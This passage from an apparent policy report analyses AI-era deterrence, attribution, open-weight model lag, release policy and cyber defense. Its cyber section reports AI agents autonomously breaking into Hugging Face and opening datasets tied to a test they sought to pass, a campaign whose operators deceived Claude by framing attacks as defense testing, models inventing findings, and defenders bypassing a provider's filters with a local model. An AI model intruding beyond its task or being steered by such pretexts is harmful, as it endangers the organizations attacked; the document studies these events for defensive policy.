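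Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would act and delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These are one analyst's judgments, and he treated the three steps as largely independent. He also gave reasons to doubt that China would lose so much power. A state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If that is right, ordinary nuclear deterrence would survive and a restricted defender would have less need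 of MAIM.

Some researchers at RAND would rather rely on the ability to withstand attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry and the systems it depends on resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking them. This would deter rivals by making attacks likely to fail, and restricted AI can do much of the work it requires.

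### Whether defenders can tell who attacked

Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. The threat of punishment, however, deters only attackers who can be identified, so a state that could attack anonymously would have as little to fear from it as a criminal in hiding.

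The record of attributing deadly physical attacks is good. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used a decade of terrorist incidents to examine whether a state could secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally, 97% were attributed to a group. They argued that tracing the group to a sponsor would not be hard either, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors.

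These figures mostly concern bombs and guns, and some groups claim responsibility because they want the publicity. A lone user of an open-weight model may have no sponsor to trace. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible, who had just died. The study is better evidence that states cannot hide behind terrorists than that police can quickly find a lone attacker. The prospect of being identified afterwards also does not deter people who plan to die in their attack.

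Many people once thought it nearly impossible to attribute attacks on computer networks. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan disputed this in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). They described attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels. Technicians establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine that with other intelligence to work out who might be behind it. Political leaders then decide how much certainty they need and what to disclose. The result depends on skill, time and the stakes, so a government that cares enough about an attack can often learn far more than the first forensic report contains. This makes major attacks, which governments will spend heavily to investigate, easier to deter than the thousands of small ones that a busy police force never investigates.

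Attackers can also plant false evidence. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korean hackers. Security researchers found that the clues were forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be much better at imitating other countries' coding styles and habits. They also ask whom a state would punish if an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacked it.

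The few public cases of attacks by AI agents are more encouraging, but these attacks were easier to trace because the companies ran the models themselves and could examine their own records. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intruders who used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for them to check. In July 2026 OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, a week after the attack ended. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented machines leaves no such records with a developer, though investigators can still trace payments and servers and use AI to search the evidence.

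*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes technical systems that would tie an agent's actions to a user or company, as a license plate ties a car to its owner. Honest operators might adopt them, and a website could turn away agents without identification. But a hacker breaking into a network would bypass such checks, so these systems would help more with escaped or misused commercial agents than with agents an attacker had built to hide.

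### Attacks below the threshold for retaliation

The condition can fail even when the victim knows who is responsible. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American critical infrastructure. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The group mostly used the victims' own administrative tools, which made it hard to distinguish from ordinary staff. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

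The United States responded more mildly than it might have to a destructive attack. The FBI got court permission to remove the group's software from hundreds of infected routers, and officials issued warnings and advice. Retaliating with force would have risked a war over an intrusion that had not yet shut anything down.

In terms of the condition, *p* was high but *r* was close to zero. Suppose the state in the earlier table has a 95% chance of being found out, but only a 1% chance of facing serious retaliation if it is. With the loss from retaliation still at 1,000, its expected loss is 9.5, so it gains from any operation worth more than that. Espionage fits the same pattern. States rarely treat it as grounds for war because they expect it of each other and conduct it themselves.

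Volt Typhoon is the best evidence against the claim that rival powers can be deterred, but the intruders' restraint so far is consistent with deterrence working for the gravest acts. Hendrycks said in the podcast that China could take down a power grid without great difficulty but refrains because the United States would probably do the same in return. That restraint could end in a war over Taiwan, when China might already expect the worst from the United States and have less reason to hold back.

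The threat of retaliation may therefore prevent a catastrophe without protecting the defender's strategic position. If AI makes spying and break-ins cheaper, a rival can run more of them, each too small to justify a response, and their combined effect can leave the defender behind. A restricted defender has to rely on denial, which means keeping these operations from succeeding. Its AI can search network records for odd behavior by apparently legitimate users, provided that someone is allowed to act on what it finds, but the rival can again match the defender's resources.

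### Evidence that would settle it

A record of serious state operations would test the view better than peace alone, which cannot confirm it. The record would list the damage each operation did or could have done, how confidently the victim attributed it and how the victim responded. If states regularly stop just short of a certain level of damage, and go further against victims who cannot retaliate, deterrence is probably responsible. If a rival carried out a destructive attack on a nuclear power's grid, expecting the victim to identify it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

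Researchers could test the attribution premise sooner. In an exercise, one team would attack a network using agents built on open-weight models, sometimes imitating a known group. Investigators would then try to name the attacker. How often they named the wrong attacker would matter as much as how often they named the right one, because a state that punishes the wrong country may start the war it hoped to prevent. Repeating the exercise with hosted models would show how much investigators depend on developers' records.

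The best evidence on whether criminal groups can be deterred would come from changes in their chance of arrest. If attacks fell when a host country began arresting hackers, and did not just move elsewhere, small attackers would be easier to deter than this view claims. Attacks by groups that a state shelters or directs would have to be studied separately, because threats may deter the state even when they do not deter the group.

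MAIM is the hardest part to test, because only a crisis between nuclear powers would test it decisively. Exercises with serving officials could at least show whether players recognize a red line when the other side approaches it gradually, and whether sabotage makes them stop or strike back. The strategy would be considerably more believable if Washington and Beijing publicly stated which AI projects they would not tolerate, and then both accepted inspections.

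## Whether AI narrows the gap between small groups and states

Small attackers are hard to deter, so defenders rely heavily on having more resources. A government that outspends a gang by 1,000 to 1 can tolerate a large handicap, but only if its lead stays near that size as AI improves. That lead consists of advantages in knowledge, skilled labor, computing power, money, materials and organization, which AI affects unequally.

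### The parts of the gap

AI probably narrows the gap in knowledge more than any other gap. An open-weight model can explain how a network protocol works or find the mistake in a plan equally well for a lone user and a ministry. The ministry gains less from the answers because it already employs people who know these things. Some know-how comes only with practice, and trials in biology test how much of that know-how a model can replace.

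AI also narrows the gap in skilled labor, at least for work done on a computer. A gang that cannot recruit a good programmer can have AI agents write and test its code. But agents need computing power to run, so whoever has more computing power can run more of them.

A downloaded model gives a group expertise but not the computing power to run thousands of copies. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Running it requires chips with enough memory to hold the parameters, and the chips must do a new round of calculation for each token the model produces. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The Chinese company Moonshot published its weights in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI. If renting one accelerator cost $2 an hour, 64 would cost about $92,000 a month. One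 installation of that size can serve many agents at once, but thousands of agents working day and night would probably need several.

Smaller models are much easier to run. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A lone attacker can therefore run a model roughly as capable as last year's best at home.

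An attacker can also pay a hosting company for each use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a 100-million-token run of a simulated attack on a company network costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. RAND's upper limit for an amateur operation, $1,000, buys 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network. A state could buy a million runs with GLM-5.2 for $46 million.

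AI lowers the cost of many tasks but gives a group little starting money, except perhaps by making fraud easier. It helps even less with obtaining materials. No model can supply plutonium or a virus sample, although one might help someone find a careless supplier. Controls on dangerous materials should therefore keep much of their value as models improve.

The effect on organization is harder to judge. An operation that lasts months needs people who keep secrets, turn up and recover from setbacks. AI agents can keep records, divide up work and replace some members, and a smaller group has fewer people who might talk to the police. But agents cannot collect cash or look after a safe house, and they may make mistakes that nobody in a small group is qualified to notice.

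### How far open-weight models trail

A small attacker who wants the abilities of the best closed models without their limits usually has to wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. Researchers estimate this wait in several ways. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures, for each day, how long it has been since the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index that covers only cyber abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company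 Artificial Analysis.

| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
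| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by December 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model | 175 days when its weights came out, 177 days by December 3 |

The Kimi figure grew because the lag increases by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The estimates show no clear trend, and their methods differ too much for comparisons to show whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's average was slightly higher than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. AISI's range was lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later figure for hacking is near the top of that range.

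The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI's estimate rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models that they haven't released. However, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

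A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

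### A head start that defenders can waste

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similarly capable models without the safeguards. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so it can leave users worse off until they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

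Commey's model includes a formula for the value of a head start. In its simplest form, a defender needs 1/*μ* years on average to put a protection into use and is equally likely to finish at any moment until it does. The chance that it finishes within a lead of *τ* years is then

1 − *e*<sup>−*μτ*</sup>.

The table applies this to leads of several lengths. The faster defender is assumed to take 4.8 months on average, as in Commey's baseline, and the slower one two years.

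| Average time to deploy | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 57% | 77% | 92% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 39% |

The slower defender would gain much less from three more months of lead than from working as fast as the other defender. A defender's chances are lower still if attackers might get a comparable model another way before the lead ends. In Commey's example, the defender needs two years on average to finish its work, and the adversary needs three months to get such a model. A head start then works only about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or is unlimited.

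Defenders can also lose the head start if limits on their AI make each patch wait for approval. Governments have started to coordinate patching. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the people responsible for critical systems. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

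People disagree about whether attackers or defenders make better use of open-weight models. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware crew, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, because a shared patch protects only the organizations that install it.

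### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

Most of Commey's paper concerns a developer that keeps a model private or releases it only to approved customers. The developer hopes to slow attackers, but the restriction also slows defenders who aren't approved, so Commey asks whether it delays attackers or defenders more.

He assumes that each group gets an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate of *λ* per year. After *t* years, the chance that a group has a substitute is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>, and the chance that it still lacks one is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. The second figure is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for that group at that date. The table gives the results after one year.

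| Group | Assumed rate per year | Chance of having a substitute | Share of usefulness that release would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists with no other route | 0 | 0% | 100% |

With these rates, withholding the model delays ordinary defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. It delays opportunists most, which is the strongest reason to withhold the model. Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Other rates can reverse the result. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

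Being delayed less does not by itself make a group better or worse for society. Commey therefore also counts the harm that opportunists do, the protection that defenders produce, other benefits of access and the lasting cost of weights that nobody can recall. He compares four policies:

- **Controlled access**, in which the developer hosts the model or chooses its users, does best when opportunists would do severe harm and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes slowly.
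- **A defender-first window**, with early access for chosen defenders and public release later, does best when misuse would be fairly high but wide defensive use is still valuable. The chosen defenders also have to deploy their protections in time.
- **Open weights with default safeguards** do best when misuse would be moderate, and the case for them strengthens as adversaries find substitutes faster. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not manage it.
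- **Open weights with few restrictions** do best only when there is very little misuse to prevent.

If adversaries can find substitutes for a restricted AI more quickly, the case for releasing it is stronger only if defenders can turn access into protection fast enough to keep up with them, and if many independent defenders would protect things that a small chosen group would miss. If opportunists would do enough damage with the released AI, controlled access is better no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes.

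With Commey's baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did slightly better than open weights with safeguards. He warns against reading that as a recommended length, because the model capped the window at two years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. When he widened or narrowed the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access varied from 8% to 32%. The percentages therefore depend on the ranges he chose and are not the odds that a policy is right.

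A rival power is a special case because it may already have a comparable model. Withholding another one then does not reduce the rival's ability, but it may deprive the defender's own companies of a useful tool. Let *b* be the yearly benefits of release outside defense, *d* the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, *m* the yearly harm from added misuse and *I* the one-time cost of losing control of the weights. With a discount rate *ρ*, release with safeguards is better if

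(*b* + *d* − *m*) / *ρ* > *I*.

For example, if *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *m* = 2 and *ρ* = 0.35, release is better unless the one-time cost exceeds 5.7. The term *m* accounts for small attackers, so they can be a reason to withhold a model even when the rival has its own.

The weakest assumption in Commey's model is that each group finds its substitute independently. In practice the most likely substitute is another developer's open-weight release, which reaches everyone on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out events that affect every group at once. Such releases also mean that opportunists usually have another route, which is to wait a few months for the next one. Withholding a single AI model may therefore delay them only until that release.

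### Theft, copying and resale

Attackers who do not want to wait for an open-weight release can try to steal a frontier model's weights or train their own model on its answers. A model trained this way is usually weaker than the original, and the thousands of requests needed may alert the provider. Attackers can also buy access from a middleman, who opens accounts and resells them to people the provider would have refused. The buyer gets the original model with its filters still in place, and loses access if the provider notices and closes the accounts.

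In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose the sophisticated adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year is split, using invented figures, into 0.15 each from theft, copying and resale and 0.50 from open-weight releases by other developers. If the developer prevented theft entirely, the adversaries' chance of having a substitute after a year would fall from 61% to 55%. If it blocked theft, copying and resale, the chance would still be 39%, because it can't control what others release.

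This arithmetic understates the importance of preventing theft, because it counts any adequate substitute as equally good. Stolen frontier weights may be months ahead of any open-weight release, and the larger that lead, the more weight security matters to a defender. Identity checks and limits on unusual use do more than weight security to curb resale and copying, although they also inconvenience legitimate customers.

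### A constant ratio can still bring more danger

AI could narrow the gap between small groups and states by giving the least capable attackers abilities that once required training or a team. But states may gain as much or more, because they have better models earlier, can run far more copies and have staff to check and use the results. Their lead may therefore hold steady or widen.

The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about absolute ability and the second is about a ratio. If a gang's capability rises from 1 to 10 while a state's rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the state is still 1,000 times as capable, but the gang can now carry out attacks that require a capability of 5.

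Mozilla's figures give a more realistic example. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months implies that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do, so the matching open-weight figure would be about 7 hours. Mozilla found that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. If both kinds kept that pace for 11 months, closed models would reach 48 hours and open-weight models 28. The ratio would be the same, but open-weight models would now have within range a job that takes an expert 20 hours, which is AISI's estimate for its simulated attack on a company network.

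The ratio might not stay constant either. Mozilla found a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But a fit to such a short history is a weak basis for a forecast, and it covers only the models, not the people who use them.

In the simple contest, a half-effective defender with a lead of 100 to 1 loses about 2% of the time, however capable both sides become. If 50 groups each attack once a year, the defender can expect about one defeat a year. If AI allows 500 groups to attack each year and each success does five times the damage, the defender can expect 50 times as much total damage with the same lead.

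Defenders can also benefit when both sides become more capable. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of searching for software flaws, enough effort by both sides leaves attackers with almost nothing to exploit. This depends on how much of its new capability a state uses for defense. If a state is not allowed to use AI to remove an intruder, or uses most of its gains to compete with a rival power, its lead over a gang may be much smaller at the point of attack than its total resources suggest.

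Commey compares the spread of AI with that of cheap drones in Ukraine. The drones gave a smaller military much wider access to reconnaissance and precise strikes. That advantage shrank once both sides had them, but both then had to pay for expensive defenses against cheap attacks. The comparison is imperfect because drones need factories and trained operators, while anyone can copy a model. Still, a weapon can leave everyone in more danger even after it stops favoring the weaker side.

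As of December 2026, there is good evidence that AI has narrowed the gap between small groups and states in access to capable models, but much less evidence that it has narrowed the gap in the other things an operation needs. For ordinary crime, a defender can probably rely on its lead for some time if it keeps using its own gains to improve protection. That lead is less reassuring against an attack that needs to succeed only once, because an attacker may become able to cause a catastrophe without narrowing the defender's lead.

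### What researchers would have to measure

Whether AI narrows the gap between small groups and states depends on how much it helps the people in each, which benchmarks don't measure because they compare only models. A direct test would give the same operation to small teams with downloaded models and to large teams with the resources and restrictions of real defenders, then repeat it without AI. The gap would narrow if AI made the small teams five times as effective and the large teams three times as effective, and widen if those figures were reversed.

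Researchers would also have to record how difficult an operation each small team could complete, because they could not tell from the ratio alone whether a team had crossed a dangerous threshold. Exercises on computer networks could begin now, but researchers would learn little from them about biology, where materials and laboratory skill matter more.

Commey lists several unmeasured quantities that policy on releasing models depends on. They include how long different attackers and defenders need to get a usable substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into a working protection, and how many attackers would act only if a model were public. Developers could publish how often their filters stop legitimate defenders and how long it takes to get an exception. Police and security companies could record how many people were behind each serious attack and which models they used. If teams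 of two or three began carrying out operations that used to take ten professionals, while defended organizations suffered no more breaches than before, AI would have made small groups more capable without overcoming the defenders' lead.

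## Cyberattacks

Cyber defense offers some of the most direct evidence on whether restricted AI is enough, because researchers can build a network, have a model attack it and measure how far the model gets. Companies have also described two real intrusions in which AI carried out most or all of the attack.

### Four jobs for a defender

A defender has to find the flaws in its software, patch them, detect intruders who get in anyway, remove them, and repair the damage. Limits on AI interfere with some of these jobs much more than others.

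Finding a software flaw takes largely the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Either way, someone reads the code, guesses where it mishandles unexpected input and tests the guess. The work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a fix and the attacker writes an exploit. A model's refusal to write exploits therefore most hinders defenders who have to prove which flaws are dangerous, such as a team with 500 reported flaws and time to fix 50.

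The limit that matters most for patching is the need for approval. A hasty fix can break the service it was meant to protect, so a careful organization tests it and has someone approve it. During the delay, attackers can work out the flaw from the published fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. But if a company would require approval no matter who wrote the patch, removing the limits on its AI would not shorten the delay.

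Restrictions interfere least with detection. A model can read network logs and raise an alarm without touching any machine or writing any exploit. Defenders can make detection easier with decoys, such as an account no honest employee would use, because any activity there is suspicious. After the attack on Hugging Face, SANS, which trains security staff, recommended using such deception liberally.

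Restrictions probably hinder incident response most, because filters may block investigators' requests, as they did at Hugging Face, and a restricted model may need permission to disconnect an infected machine. Commey points out that a model that is an adequate substitute for finding flaws may not be adequate for reconstructing an attack or deploying a patch. A company may therefore have excellent AI for reviewing its code but no AI it can use in an emergency.

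### What models can do to an undefended network

AISI compares models using The Last Ones, a simulated 20-hour attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the model to do better with more.

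A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck on that network's ordinary office systems. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed that trend, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

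Small attackers are more likely to use an open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an assessment of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI published jointly in July. The table combines the assessment's results on The Last Ones with the earlier results.

| Model | Results published | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
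| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest closed models | July 2026 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it was much weaker than the closed models at writing exploits. In a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of those models than the evaluators did.

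Nobody was defending these networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it planned new tests with monitoring and live response. Real attackers also have to get into the network first.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a live defense might matter. Suppose a model would finish 60% of attempts if left alone, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing it at each of the 32 steps. If the defender removes the model as soon as it is noticed, the model finishes only 12% of attempts. If removal needs an approval that takes as long as 16 of the model's steps, the model finishes 26%. Good detection is therefore much less useful when nobody may act on it quickly. An hour's delay also does more harm when the intruder is an AI agent than when it is a human,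 because the agent gets more done in that hour.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found the models of early 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. That favors defenders who are watching for attacks. But a full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker with little money could afford to fail many times.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. It named the campaign GTG-1002 and later attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the operators built a system around Anthropic's coding agent and deceived the model by presenting the work as a test of defenses. The AI then looked for flaws, broke in, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and documented its work, with people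 stepping in at only a few decision points.

The operators targeted about 30 technology, financial and chemical companies and government bodies. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators used mostly open-source tools, and the new element was the volume of work they could direct. Their main difficulty was that the model exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so people had to check its results.

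The attackers therefore also had people checking their AI's work. A defender whose AI needs human approval only for a few major actions would not necessarily be slower than these attackers. It would be slower if every minor step needed approval, or if the attackers' next model no longer needed checking.

The limits on Claude did not stop the campaign's operators from using it in attacks. But Anthropic hosts the model, so it could see the activity on its own systems and disrupt it, which no developer can do with an open-weight model.

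### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 with no human operators. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, according to the company's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face used language models to separate real signs of trouble from the daily noise in its security records, and said that correlating these signals revealed the intrusion. Its staff then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day. Because the agents had spread over a weekend, slow human response may have done the company more harm than any limit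 on its AI.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models behind the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had reduced the models' refusals to test how well they could hack. By the time OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing how it happened.

According to Fortune (2026), the hosted models whose filters blocked that reconstruction were Anthropic's. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face reported no such obstruction to detecting the attack, so the safeguards hindered only one part of the response. The company got around them by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. A company without the hardware or staff to do this might have faced days of manual work.

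Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. SANS gave the same advice and added that a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute. It also warned that such an attacker does not pause between phases and leaves partly invented evidence, and that many response plans do not anticipate this.

The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes findings that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test they were trying to pass. This is only weak evidence of strong defenses, because the agents wanted test answers. A Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack told Fortune that the agent had not been trying to break things. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or hold it for ransom might have done far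 more in two and a half days.

### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

A fairer comparison would give attack and defense the same model and the same amount of time. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking legally. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent got only a network address.

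The 23 matches gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: the same, with no intrusion at any time | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders did significantly better than the attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success. Their advantage disappeared when they also had to keep every service running. Under the two stricter standards, the attackers succeeded more often, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant with so few matches.

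Of the 25 defending agents that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Sometimes the cause was a change other than the fix, such as a broken remote-login setting. An unsupervised defender can therefore take down the service it is protecting, as an attacker might. Requiring a person to approve patches slows the defense but may also prevent outages, so counting every approval as a handicap would overstate how much restrictions weaken the defense.

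These matches are weak evidence about today's models. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and 15 minutes gave both sides very little time. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything, so some machines stayed safe because the attackers were unskilled. The two lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

Defensive AI has also had some success outside contests, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite two examples. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found another flaw in SQLite, a critical one that only attackers had known about, and the developers patched it before anyone could exploit it. IBM found that organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. The savings may not all come from AI, since organizations that invest in it are probably better run in other ways.

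### Early access for chosen defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too powerful, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations early access for defensive work. Anthropic said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which vendors could then fix for all their users.

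OpenAI's Daybreak removes much of the handicap for customers who qualify, but they need approval before an emergency. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program only after the attack on Hugging Face.

A small group of chosen defenders will also miss some things because, as Commey notes, it covers fewer kinds of code, languages and places than many independent maintainers would. A program limited to large companies could secure the most popular browsers but miss the billing software that thousands of clinics use.

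Defenders can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. Fable became available abroad again on July 1, with tighter guardrails. Later that month, Fable was one of the models that blocked Hugging Face's requests, though the tighter guardrails may not have been the reason.

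Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without frontier developers should not depend on foreign companies alone for cyber defense. Their remedies include negotiated guarantees of access and a supply of open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone call companies that patch slowly "trailing-edge organizations" and say they run old software and have small security staffs. The British survey they cite also found that only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. Trailing-edge organizations have often escaped serious attack because skilled hackers are scarce and prefer more valuable victims.

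Cheaper attacks make more companies profitable to attack. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer has a 10% chance of earning a $20,000 ransom, so it is worth $2,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 of skilled labor, a criminal looking for profit will leave the company alone. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the company's defenses are no worse. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack. A company that catches up with today's best practice could then still be too slow to fix flaws before attackers use them.

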